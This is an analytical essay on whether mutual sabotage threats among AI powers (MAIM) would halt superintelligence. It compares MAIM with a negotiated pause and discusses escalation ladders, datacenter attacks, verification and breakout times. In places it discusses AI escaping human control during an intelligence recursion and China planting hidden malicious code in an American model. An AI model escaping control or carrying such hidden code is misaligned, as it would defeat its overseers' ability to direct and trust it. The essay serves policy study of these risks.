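# Whether Mutual Deterrence Among AI Powers Would Amount to a Halt on Superintelligence

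## The two regimes, and what would count as a halt

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed standoff in which each state expects its rivals to disable any AI project that threatens their survival. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) described it in their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect great powers to threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for superintelligence, and say these threats could hold it back without a treaty. Other researchers want governments to negotiate a pause, an agreement to stop specified kinds of AI development until certain conditions are met. Both proposals aim to keep superintelligence from arriving before the world can handle it, but it is much less clear that they would have the same effect.

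### Superintelligence, and two reasons to fear it

Superintelligence here means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is close to the wording of Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics. Writers define the term somewhat differently. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, counts a system as superintelligent if it exceeds human capabilities in every strategically important domain, even if it is mediocre at other tasks.

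The Trump administration uses the term more loosely than these definitions do, preferring "superintelligence", or "SI", as its name for AI in general. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* explains the term as what most people call AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which in this usage means a dialogue about AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) gives US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's description of the agenda, which includes no limits on what either country may build. The two sides would compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, and would set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

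Frontier development means building AI systems more capable than any that exist. Companies do this now with human researchers in charge and AI helping. In an intelligence recursion, many AIs would instead design the next generation without human researchers. Much of the argument for MAIM depends on the possibility of such a recursion. Two critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that any state could pull decisively ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI capability. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a small lead could become a huge one if the leader starts a recursion before its rivals, because it could then scale up its research enormously. Nobody has run such a recursion to completion, so the size of the jump is a forecast.

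A state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers might develop weapons that its rivals cannot counter, perhaps including missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja put less weight on any particular weapon than on speed, since such a state could invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else. This would give it a strategic monopoly, meaning complete and lasting dominance over all other states. Promises of good behaviour would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja note that Russia, for example, would take little comfort from an American assurance that US superintelligence was for peaceful use.

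The state that starts a recursion may be unable to control what comes out, because the AIs have broad licence to design their successors and people oversee very little of the process. A loss of control would endanger the state's allies as well as its enemies. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has come to stress this risk. In November 2026, according to VOA, he wrote that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people.

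A government that worries only about a rival's success has reason to stop the rival and continue its own work, while one that also expects to lose control of its own system has reason to stop everyone, including itself. Whether mutual threats would produce general restraint or a race that includes sabotage therefore depends a good deal on which fear dominates in Washington and Beijing.

### Restraint by threat

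Here, a deterrence regime means restraint that rests on threats of sabotage. MAIM is the best-known version. *Refining MAIM* (2025) is a critical essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting frontier AI. According to the essay, any such regime needs an unwanted action to deter, a red line that triggers a response, and a threat that the other side believes. To be believed, the side making the threat must have both the capability, meaning the technical means to carry it out, and the will to do so despite the consequences for itself.

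In the standard picture, the United States and China threaten each other, and other states could take part, including some with no serious AI programme. The threats are meant to deter "destabilizing" AI projects, which are those that could upset the balance of power. Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Ordinary frontier development is permitted, at least at first, though Hendrycks and Khoja allow that states could later agree on earlier red lines with wider safety margins.

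The response comes in steps, which the MAIM literature calls an escalation ladder:

1. Espionage, through which a state learns how far a rival has got.
2. Covert sabotage, which degrades the project without any public admission.
3. Overt cyberattack, which the attacker wants the rival to notice.
4. Physical strikes on datacenters or the power infrastructure that feeds them.
5. Wider hostilities, against assets that have nothing to do with AI.

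A maiming attack is an attack on the AI project itself, whether by covert interference or by missile. Abecassis thinks an escalation ladder is useful because it gives the other side chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder measures will work. Hendrycks and Khoja also see early, limited attacks as a way to tell a rival that it has crossed a line if talks have failed to settle what counts as unacceptable.

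Threats can discourage in two ways, and the ladder contains both. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* compares it to securing a car with a camera or an anti-theft device, which doesn't harm the thief but makes the theft a poor prospect. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the act's failure, such as economic sanctions in response to an invasion, so that the offender would be worse off even if the act succeeded. Sabotaging an AI project or striking its datacenter is denial, because the harm to the offender is the loss of the project. Wider hostilities are punishment. Abecassis notes that strategists often regard denial as more stable and less escalatory than punishment, but that it may not deter unless it makes failure almost certain.

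The trigger for a response is also clearer in military denial than in the AI version. *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (The American Interest, 2015) explains that an invading army has to run into forces stationed near the likely point of attack, which leaves little room for misreading. An AI project crosses no border, so outsiders have to judge whether a rival's research has turned into a recursion.

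The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War arrangement in which a nuclear attack would bring a devastating reply. The name can mislead, because under MAIM a state acts first, sabotaging a project it sees as an imminent threat. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the prospect of sabotage deters even if nobody can prove who carried it out. They hope MAIM will forestall superintelligence "for some years", until states can move to something more verifiable. Its minimal form needs no new treaty, while the sturdier forms include verification (checking that a state is keeping to a limit) and enforcement, which brings them closer to the alternative.

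### Restraint by agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), includes a draft agreement for a negotiated pause. The draft gives a fair idea of what such an agreement would contain.

The United States and China would lead the agreement through a joint executive council and bring in as many other countries as possible, offering shared access to AI infrastructure and imposing sanctions on reluctant countries. The agreement would limit compute, the chips and processing time that go into AI. The draft prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or arithmetic operations, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly four times the permitted maximum. The agreement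 would also limit research that leads towards superintelligence or that would make compliance harder to verify.

A technical body would check all this. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a verification authority that employs its own inspectors and might draw its staff from certain signatory countries. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to AI chips, and nobody could keep more than a small cluster, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Research leaves less to inspect than chips do, so governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and their own intelligence services.

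The draft has no fixed end date. Its suggested conditions for lifting the limits include a years-long record of success in making AI systems do what people intend, expert consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to carry development forward. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call a worldwide moratorium of this kind a "Halt" and think meeting the conditions could take decades. They distinguish it from an "Off Switch", the legal and technical machinery for a halt, which governments could build without ever using.

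There is little political support for using it. Scher and colleagues concede that the will for their agreement does not exist. In November 2026 President Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported, although in the same month Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

The two regimes overlap. A pause is also ultimately backed by force. If diplomacy and sanctions fail, the draft lets members use "other means" to disrupt a forbidden project, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in 2023 that signatories to a moratorium should be willing to bomb a rogue datacenter. Threats might also produce an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which an American company, working with its government, builds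 an AI that can do almost all remote work. China, which has far fewer chips, threatens war if development continues. To avoid war, the two governments make a mostly one-sided deal under which China checks that American development is moving slowly, perhaps in return for older models or a share of the economic gains.

The regimes differ in where the limit comes from. Under a pause, states agree in advance on what none of them may do, accept verification, and reserve force for violators. Under deterrence, each state decides what it will tolerate from others and restrains itself as far as it fears their response.

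### The test

Barnett and Scher describe their "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, which resembles MAIM, as one where AI development is *slow*. In a Halt it stops. The difference could be one of degree, since a sufficiently slow project looks much like a stopped one, so a useful test has to allow for degrees. A regime amounts to a halt to the extent that it:

1. stops the activity that leads to superintelligence;
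2. binds every state able to build it;
3. lasts long enough to matter;
4. does all this reliably.

A halt first has to limit the right activity, and both regimes can fail to do so. A pause that controlled only chips would let algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs ten times the permitted maximum today would fit under the limit in a little over two years. Their draft restricts research as well for this reason. A deterrence regime with its red line at recursion would let everything short of recursion continue.

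The second part concerns states that could build superintelligence, a group that may grow as chips and knowledge spread. A treaty binds only its members, so it needs some way to constrain the other states. A threat of sabotage has the advantage of not needing the target's consent, but it works only where someone is able and willing to carry it out.

How long a delay needs to be depends on what the time is for. Hendrycks and Khoja want some years to build a more stable arrangement. Scher and colleagues want enough time to learn how to control superintelligence. They think five years might cut the risk substantially, but they are not confident it would be enough. A regime could meet the first standard and fall well short of the second. Under either standard, delay counts towards a halt in proportion to what people could get done in it.

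Reliability is how likely the restraint is to hold when a government badly wants superintelligence and believes it can get away with building it. This is the hardest part to observe, because a decade without violations might mean that the regime worked or that nobody had yet tried very hard to break it.

Whether a regime is worth having is a separate question from whether it would amount to a halt. Hendrycks and Khoja say outright that MAIM need not prevent superintelligence to be useful, because it could push a determined rival towards less dangerous methods, make it spend resources on protecting its project, and expose its intentions. A state could get all of these benefits while its rival kept building.

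Passing one of the four parts does not make up for failing another. If the United States alone stopped all frontier development and all the research behind it, it would completely pass the first part within its borders but fail the second. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Both figures are rough, and they measure only the time others would need to reach today's frontier. How much longer it would take them to reach superintelligence is unknown.

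Deterrence could also fail in the opposite way. Threats could keep every capable state from starting a recursion for ten years while companies everywhere went on building better models with human researchers nominally in charge. The regime would do well on reach and duration. But Abecassis expects AI's speedup of AI research to rise smoothly, and if he is right, those companies could get most of the way to superintelligence without anyone clearly crossing the line on any given day.

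## The case that mutual threats would hold superintelligence back

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that great powers will threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence whether or not anyone advises them to, which is why it calls MAIM the default. It also recommends that governments manage the standoff so that it discourages dangerous projects without starting a war. Someone could accept the prediction but dislike the recommendation, or think that no standoff will exist unless governments work to create one. The claim that threats would hold superintelligence back depends mostly on the prediction.

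### Why rivals would feel threatened

The argument starts from military power. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison would hold only if such a state could escape nuclear deterrence, which currently protects weaker powers from stronger ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two ways that analysts think this could happen. AI might find and destroy an opponent's submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving the opponent little to retaliate with, or it might design a missile defence that lets nothing through.

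Some scholars doubt that superintelligence would let a state attack its rivals safely. According to Rendall and colleagues, James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart such an attempt and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others think espionage would make any lead short-lived. If these scholars are right, the first state to build superintelligence would be richer and better armed than its rivals but still could not risk attacking them.

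The case for MAIM can still hold up to a point despite these doubts, because governments act on what they believe about their rivals. Rendall and colleagues note that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. But sabotaging a nuclear power's most valuable project is itself dangerous, and a government that only half believes in the monopoly may decide to accept the risk.

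Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. If its developer made 10,000 copies, it would have the equivalent of roughly a million extra researchers working around the clock. Progress wouldn't be a million times faster, because they would all need chips to run their experiments. But the argument doesn't depend on such a large speed-up. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into a year.

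A tenfold speed-up would turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose two states are level and one starts a recursion six months before the other. In those six months it makes five years' worth of progress while its rival makes half a year's, so it is four and a half years ahead when the rival begins. This is why Hendrycks and Khoja are not persuaded by the point that the United States and China are only months apart.

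Nobody knows how large the speed-up would be. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts in which more than half of respondents thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would be more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. The question was about technology in general, and sceptics reply that brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production. That objection seems stronger for weapons than for AI research, much of which takes place on computers. A state might therefore get superintelligence quickly but new weapons more slowly, which would give rivals some extra time to respond.

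A recursion may also start soon. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research. Christiano is a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. If he is right, governments have little time to decide how they would respond to a rival's recursion.

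A rival would have reason to interfere whether or not the state running the recursion kept control of it, so the rival doesn't have to settle the difficult technical question of whether the AI would obey its makers. The three authors apply this reasoning to an imagined Chinese lead in *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed published the same week as the paper. If Beijing reached the cusp of superintelligence first, they write, Washington might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese datacenters whether or not Beijing could control what it was building. They expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to do much the same to an American project. Putin has little chance of getting the technology first, so he would lose little if nobody built it.

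The evidence that governments see things this way is mixed so far. According to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, Xi warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026 and said a month later that countries must work together to keep AI under human control. But China's government rejects calls to slow down. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Beijing views them as an American effort to assert technological dominance, and that US leaders' main concern about China and AI is competition. In Washington, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing AI safeguards into law would lose the race to China. All of this is consistent with two governments that want to win a race, but MAIM requires that they also see a rival's victory as worth stopping by force.

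Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to become prepared to deter rival AI projects. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little reason to spy on a rival's AI projects or prepare attacks on its datacenters, since that is their job even when the stakes are low. Attitudes can also change as the technology does. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. This is a good answer to the objection that states would be unprepared. It is less convincing about the decision to attack, which political leaders would have to make while their own companies were pursuing the same technology.

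### Why a bid would probably fail

A motive for sabotage would not deter anyone if AI projects were hard to sabotage, but Hendrycks and Khoja think they are easy targets. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacenters so large and hot that developers cannot easily hide them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax enough for a well-resourced state to steal their information. They also say the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years.

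A developer could try to protect itself by burying its datacenters. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and it would divert money from chips. Cooling the datacenters and replacing old chips would be difficult. Hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise the project, and rivals would have years to interfere with construction. A state that protected its project this way would therefore fall behind one that didn't, at least in the near term.

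A rival could also attack a datacenter without going near it. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of strategic competition over AI, compares datacenters as possible targets to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. Besides physical attack, it considers interference through space systems, cyberspace and supply chains. It also describes information operations that would inflame local resentment of datacenters and of the electricity and water projects that serve them. These information operations might delay construction for a long time without a missile strike, but they would be little use against a recursion already under way.

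The case is stronger because there are several potential saboteurs, and a state trying to build superintelligence would have to stop all of them. If three rivals each had an independent, even chance of disabling a project, it would survive one time in eight. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a project that had learned to stop one intruder would be better at stopping the others. Still, a government planning such a project would have to worry about Russia as well as its main competitor, and possibly about some of its own allies.

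If a government expects its project to fail, it has little reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues think this may lead to a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, reduces the risk of losing control, and frustrates attempts at monopoly. States would only have to recognise their situation for this to happen.

American policy does not yet reflect that recognition. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for a national AI deterrence strategy and says it would fill "a significant gap in U.S. strategy". The proposed strategy is also quite different from MAIM. Washington would commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if another state attacked American AI infrastructure or stole model weights, the files that make up a trained model. The detailed policy would be largely classified, and foreign governments would see a shorter, vaguer statement.

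Such a strategy would aim to protect American projects from sabotage. MAIM depends on both sides remaining vulnerable to sabotage, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If the United States managed to deter attacks on its datacenters while keeping its ability to attack Chinese ones, the threats would restrain only China. A standoff may be coming, as the op-ed suggests in saying that MAIM *will become* the default regime. But a government can try to avoid the standoff, and protecting its own AI industry is an obvious way to do so.

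### Pre-emption in place of retaliation

Much of the early criticism of MAIM compared it unfavourably with nuclear deterrence. The victim of a nuclear attack can retaliate only if some of its weapons survive and it knows who launched the attack. Wildeford and Delaney argued that retaliation would be less reliable under MAIM, and that states might not be able to tell who had sabotaged a project.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are the wrong standards because MAIM relies on pre-emption, which they liken to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. Pre-emption doesn't require any state to survive a first strike and retaliate, and the builder loses its project no matter who attacks.

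The reply is clearer than parts of its authors' earlier TIME op-ed, in which they wrote that a destabilising project would "provoke retaliation" but also described the sabotage as pre-emptive. To deter a rival, retaliation has to be painful enough to outweigh the benefits of superintelligence, which could be enormous. Pre-emption has to stop the project, and be repeated whenever the rival rebuilds. It could hold back even a government that no threat would deter, if the attacks kept succeeding.

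Hendrycks and Khoja seem to be right that a company whose training runs keep failing has a reason to give up even if it can't identify the culprit. But it has to realise that sabotage is the cause. If it mistakes subtle interference for a software fault, it will fix the fault and carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja also want early attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line. This is difficult to do anonymously, because an unexplained failure can slow a project down without showing its owners which activities they would have to stop.

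Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and his colleagues raised a different problem. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up to avoid an attack or carries on and is attacked. Since the loss is essentially the same, a credible threat might not persuade anyone to stop, and a determined government might as well take the risk.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the government would lose more by trying than this suggests, since it would have to pay for protection and its defiance would invite stronger measures. They don't believe a state expecting this would pursue superintelligence regardless of the consequences. If one did, they add, MAIM would still be useful because it would slow that state down.

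The second half of that answer supports MAIM as a policy, but it also implies that MAIM might slow a bid for superintelligence without halting it. How much the slowing matters depends on how long each attack would set a project back. Hendrycks and Khoja give an estimate only for blocking chip supplies, which they put at months or years. Several critics think sabotage would not delay a determined state long enough to stop it.

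### What would stop and what would go on

Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent a sudden leap to superintelligence while most other work on AI continues. They say that the MAIM standoff may postpone superintelligence, yet they conclude that their measures "do not halt but stabilize progress". A table comparing approaches puts MAIM under medium control and "Pause AI" under high control. These statements are consistent if "progress" means AI development in general.

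Hendrycks and colleagues considered a moratorium and rejected it. A typical proposal would have states pause once their models showed hazardous capabilities such as skill at hacking, but they object that armed forces want exactly these capabilities. They argue that without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would carry on itself, and that without the threat of force, states would break their promises. In their view, a pause based on goodwill would fail, and some state would attempt a recursion anyway.

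The paper's supporters did not present it as a plan to stop AI either. Varun Krovi, who runs the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's organisation, said in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *New proposal to prevent catastrophic escalation* that policymakers should adopt the strategy "to ensure U.S. leadership" and realise the promise of AI. Deterrence is one of the strategy's three parts. The second is nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI and the chips behind it away from rogue actors. The third, competitiveness, calls for more AI development of several kinds.

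| Activity | Under MAIM | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence recursion | Barred | It is the authors' main example of an activity worth deterring |
| A unilateral bid for strategic monopoly | Barred | It threatens the survival of other states |
| Consumer AI services | Continue | The authors want rivals to be able to recognise these datacenters and leave them alone |
| Military AI | Continues | The authors want armed forces to adopt AI to stay competitive |
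| Chip manufacturing | Continues | The authors want the United States to build more chips at home |
| Ordinary model improvement | Continues | Human researchers who use AI as an aid are not running a recursion |

A regime meets the first part of the test for a halt if it stops the activity that leads to superintelligence. MAIM would stop the fastest known candidate for that activity, a recursion. If superintelligence can't be built without a recursion, preventing every recursion would prevent superintelligence. If human researchers could also build it with ordinary methods, MAIM would delay superintelligence, perhaps by a great deal, but wouldn't prevent it.

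Even in the more favourable case, the permitted work would make the barred work easier. Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence is twenty years of ordinary research away and that a recursion would go ten times as fast. A state that started a recursion today would need two years. If everyone kept to ordinary research for ten years, a state that then started a recursion would need only one. Its breakout time, meaning the time from permitted activity to the capability others want to prevent, would have halved without anyone breaking a rule. It would probably shrink further, because a decade of chip manufacturing would let the state run many more copies of its AI researchers. MAIM's threats would have to work faster and faster to remain equally effective.

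By contrast, MIRI's draft agreement would cap training and restrict research to keep breakout time long. MAIM therefore does noticeably worse than a pause on the first part of the test, but far better than no restraint at all. If a regime can stop only one activity, a recursion is a sensible choice, because it is where a small lead could become a monopoly and where people would have the least control over events.

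MAIM could stop more than this if rivals were nervous enough. A bid for monopoly is a vaguer category than a recursion, and the op-ed applies the threat to any destabilising project, "especially those aiming for superintelligence". Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. A Chinese official who took those plans seriously might regard a very large American training run as the start of a bid, even if human researchers were in charge. If both governments thought like this, fear of sabotage could discourage much ordinary frontier development. But they might also be relaxed about each other's progress until quite late, in which case almost nothing would stop. How much stopped would therefore depend on how the most anxious state capable of sabotage interpreted its rivals' work, which is hard to predict and could change with a new government.

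### A pause under another name

Some writers have noticed how close MAIM comes to a moratorium. Abecassis of MIRI begins his critique of MAIM with Yudkowsky's call for a moratorium backed by airstrikes on rogue datacenters. Yudkowsky's proposal assumes that outsiders can tell when AI progress reaches a certain level, and that they can forestall smarter-than-human systems by intervening at that point. MAIM assumes much the same. If no such level exists, or if outsiders notice it too late, neither Yudkowsky's airstrikes nor MAIM's sabotage would do what their advocates want.

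Others have used the paper to argue for stopping. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, an opinion piece from September 2026, quotes the physicist Max Tegmark's remark that an "AGI race is a suicide race" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) and says that Schmidt reached the same conclusion with Hendrycks and Wang. The piece argues that a responsible government would stop the further development of superintelligence now. Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang do oppose a race for monopoly, but the piece omits their support for building chips and arming the military with AI, which readers would be unlikely to expect from Tegmark's remark.

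Hendrycks and Khoja see a pause as something MAIM might make possible, rather than as an alternative to it. They call the tools of MAIM "the scaffolding for legitimately enforceable agreements". Wary states would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt, they argue, unless someone could detect violations and stop them. Spying and sabotage are a crude way to do both. They also give states a reason to accept inspections, since a government can use inspections to show that its datacenters are harmless.

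Jeremie and Edouard Harris, co-founders of Gladstone AI, a firm that has advised the US government on AI risk, reason along similar lines. Interviewed by Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they dismiss a formal treaty because the US Senate would have to ratify it. They expect a deadly AI accident to push Trump and Xi into negotiating a slowdown directly. Because the United States could not currently be confident that China was complying, they want it to prepare its enforcement tools before the accident happens. In their scenario, the halt would come from the deal, and the tools would be meant to make China keep to it.

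## The case that sabotage would delay superintelligence, not stop it

The Harrises' plan and MAIM both need tools that can stop a rival's AI project. MAIM's best-known critics mostly accept that rivals could sabotage one another, but they doubt that sabotage would stop a government that badly wanted superintelligence, since it could protect itself, threaten to retaliate, or start again.

### What an attack would achieve

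Abecassis, of MIRI, wrote his critique of MAIM around seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, which must be visible, clearly communicated and impossible to bypass. The other four concern the threat and the government that receives it. The threatening government needs the capability and the will to make its threat believable. The threatened harm must outweigh what the other government hopes to gain (potency), and that government must weigh harms and benefits when it decides (responsiveness).

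Sabotage may not be able to stop a project, because developers can recover from most attacks. If a rival corrupted a training run, the developers would probably notice, since they track a model's performance closely during training. They could then return to the last version saved before the damage and lose only some progress. Delaney describes an attack that restarting might not fix, in which China plants hidden malicious code in an American model, or just claims to have done so. Washington might then be afraid to use the model for military work. The United States would still have its AI, but it would get less power from it.

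Destroying chips would do more lasting damage, provided the attacker reached most of them. But a country's AI chips vary in make, owner and location. Abecassis expects defenders to notice malicious code and contain it, by cutting the power if necessary, before it reaches close to all of them. Even Stuxnet, the worm that broke Iranian centrifuges, damaged only a fraction of its possible targets. It would also be hard to hit enough of the hardware with missiles and drones. Michael Mazarr of RAND goes further, writing in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

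How many targets an attacker must hit depends on its goal. To interrupt one recursion, it might only have to disable the few sites with enough chips to run it. Hendrycks and Khoja have strong support on this point, because frontier development depends on enormous datacenters and a fragile supply chain. Keeping a large country from trying again for ten years is a much bigger job, because the attacker would have to find and disable each replacement while the other side learned from every attack.

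Abecassis also draws on tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies in an imagined crisis. In two of these, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. Abecassis has not yet seen a scenario in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. He admits that the sample is small. The exercises are also fairly weak evidence about real attacks, because the organizers have to guess how much damage each attack would do.

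The pattern in the games is at least easy to explain, because attackers can stop a project for good only by undoing work as fast as the staff can do it. A project that needs two years of uninterrupted work would still finish in four if it lost six months of every twelve to attacks. Attacks on hardware also leave the research intact, and better algorithms reduce the hardware that the next attempt needs. A reader commenting on Delaney's essay calculated that if efficiency keeps improving about threefold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion now will cost about $4 million in five years. A government could hide a run of that size much more easily.

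Some attacks could do far more damage. According to Delaney, a few nuclear detonations high above the United States would produce an electromagnetic pulse that wrecked electronics and power grids across the continent, perhaps setting AI back by years. But he thinks China is much less likely to use severe options than mild ones. A cyberattack takes little resolve to order and might delay the target by a few months. Attacks that could delay it by years would risk nuclear war, so a rival might reasonably doubt that anyone would order them.

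Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the escalation ladder to show an attacker's resolve. Abecassis agrees that this might help an attacker be taken seriously. But escalating in steps takes time, and Mazarr points out that the attacker might not have enough. If the target reached superintelligence before the serious attacks began, it could use its new AI to block them.

### Seven contrasts with nuclear deterrence

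In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney of the think tank IAPS list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. They think AI sabotage clearly lacks four of these and may lack the other three.

| Nuclear deterrence | Problem for AI sabotage | Reply from MAIM's defenders |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger | AI improves gradually | A recursion is a usable trigger, and vague threats can also deter |
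| Defenders can see missiles coming | A state might hide or disperse its project | Today's projects are large and visible, and states can press for inspections |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could help an attacker to imitate another country | The threat works even if nobody can identify the saboteur |
| Enough weapons survive to strike back | Nobody knows what would survive an attack by advanced AI | MAIM relies on acting first |
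| Retaliation would almost certainly succeed | Sabotage may fail, and the owner can rebuild | Current AI projects are easy to disrupt |
| Warheads do not launch themselves | AI may escape human control | This gives rivals another reason to intervene |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think in terms of MAIM | Security agencies will work it out as AI advances |

Pre-emption removes some of these problems. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that nuclear deterrence has succeeded even though events have strained its textbook assumptions, such as rational leaders and a secure ability to strike back. Another defender of MAIM, commenting on the article, adds that the theory is about sabotaging AI *projects*, while some of the seven contrasts seem to imagine AIs attacking each other.

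But pre-emption makes the fifth contrast more important, because destroying half of a rival's datacenters might only slow the rival down, whereas destroying half of an attacker's cities in retaliation would still be a terrible punishment. Pre-emptive sabotage therefore has to be more thorough than nuclear retaliation, even though the effects of its weapons are much less certain.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that superintelligence would bring domination, because the gap between the United States and China is small and China could very likely steal an American model. Nuclear powers could also protect their arsenals against AI, for example by isolating their command systems from outside networks, as Delaney notes in his later essay. He considers a speculative attack in which tiny drones block missile launchers, and expects it would still miss some launchers, potentially leaving dozens of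 warheads for retaliation.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and in some fields well before others. Scientists would have to validate its discoveries and factories would have to make its products, which could take years. No country would therefore gain absolute power over the rest all at once.

The main reply is still that a recursion could turn a small lead into a large one. The commenter who defended MAIM also suggests that stealing a model is arguably a maiming attack, since it narrows the lead. Theft might well prevent a monopoly, but it would not hold back superintelligence, because two states would have the model instead of one.

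If the critics are right about domination, the consequences for MAIM are mixed, because a government that expects less from superintelligence has less reason to risk a war over a rival's project but also less reason to defy threats against its own. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), foreign security officials may grow more afraid of a decisive American advantage as AI improves, even if nobody knows whether such an advantage is technically possible. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking show no such fear so far.

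### When racing would still pay

A simple calculation shows the force of the objection by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND that giving up an AI project costs a state about as much as losing it to sabotage. Let *q* be the chance that rivals stop a state's bid for superintelligence, *G* the value to the state of succeeding, *S* the value of trying and losing the project to sabotage, and *R* the value of holding back. A government that goes by the average outcome will race if

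(1 − *q*)*G* + *qS* > *R*

The numbers below are illustrative. They show how the decision changes, not what superintelligence is worth to anyone.

| Situation | *G* | *S* | *R* | Chance of being stopped that would deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage is slightly worse than restraint | 100 | −5 | 0 | Above 95% |
| Rivals also inflict severe punishment | 100 | −400 | 0 | Above 20% |
| Success might mean losing control | −10 | −5 | 0 | None needed |
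| The same, but the rival may be racing | −10 | −85 | −80 | Above 93% |

If a state risks only the sabotage of its AI project, it loses very little by trying, so even a small chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. Sabotage that worked nine times out of ten would not deter it. If the state also faced punishment, much less reliable sabotage would be enough, because failure would leave it far worse off than restraint. Abecassis makes this point about potency, arguing that if attacks on AI projects can only cause delays, MAIM needs threats of wider harm, which he considers much more dangerous than the threat to disable a project.

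Hendrycks and Khoja would dispute the −5 because they expect a defiant state to face protection costs and stronger measures. If protection costs 20 whether the bid succeeds or fails, the chance of being stopped needed to deter the state in the first row falls from 95% to about 76%. That helps MAIM, but the protection would also make the project harder to stop. The stronger measures could matter more. If they are severe enough, the state is in the second row, and it is mainly punishment that deters it.

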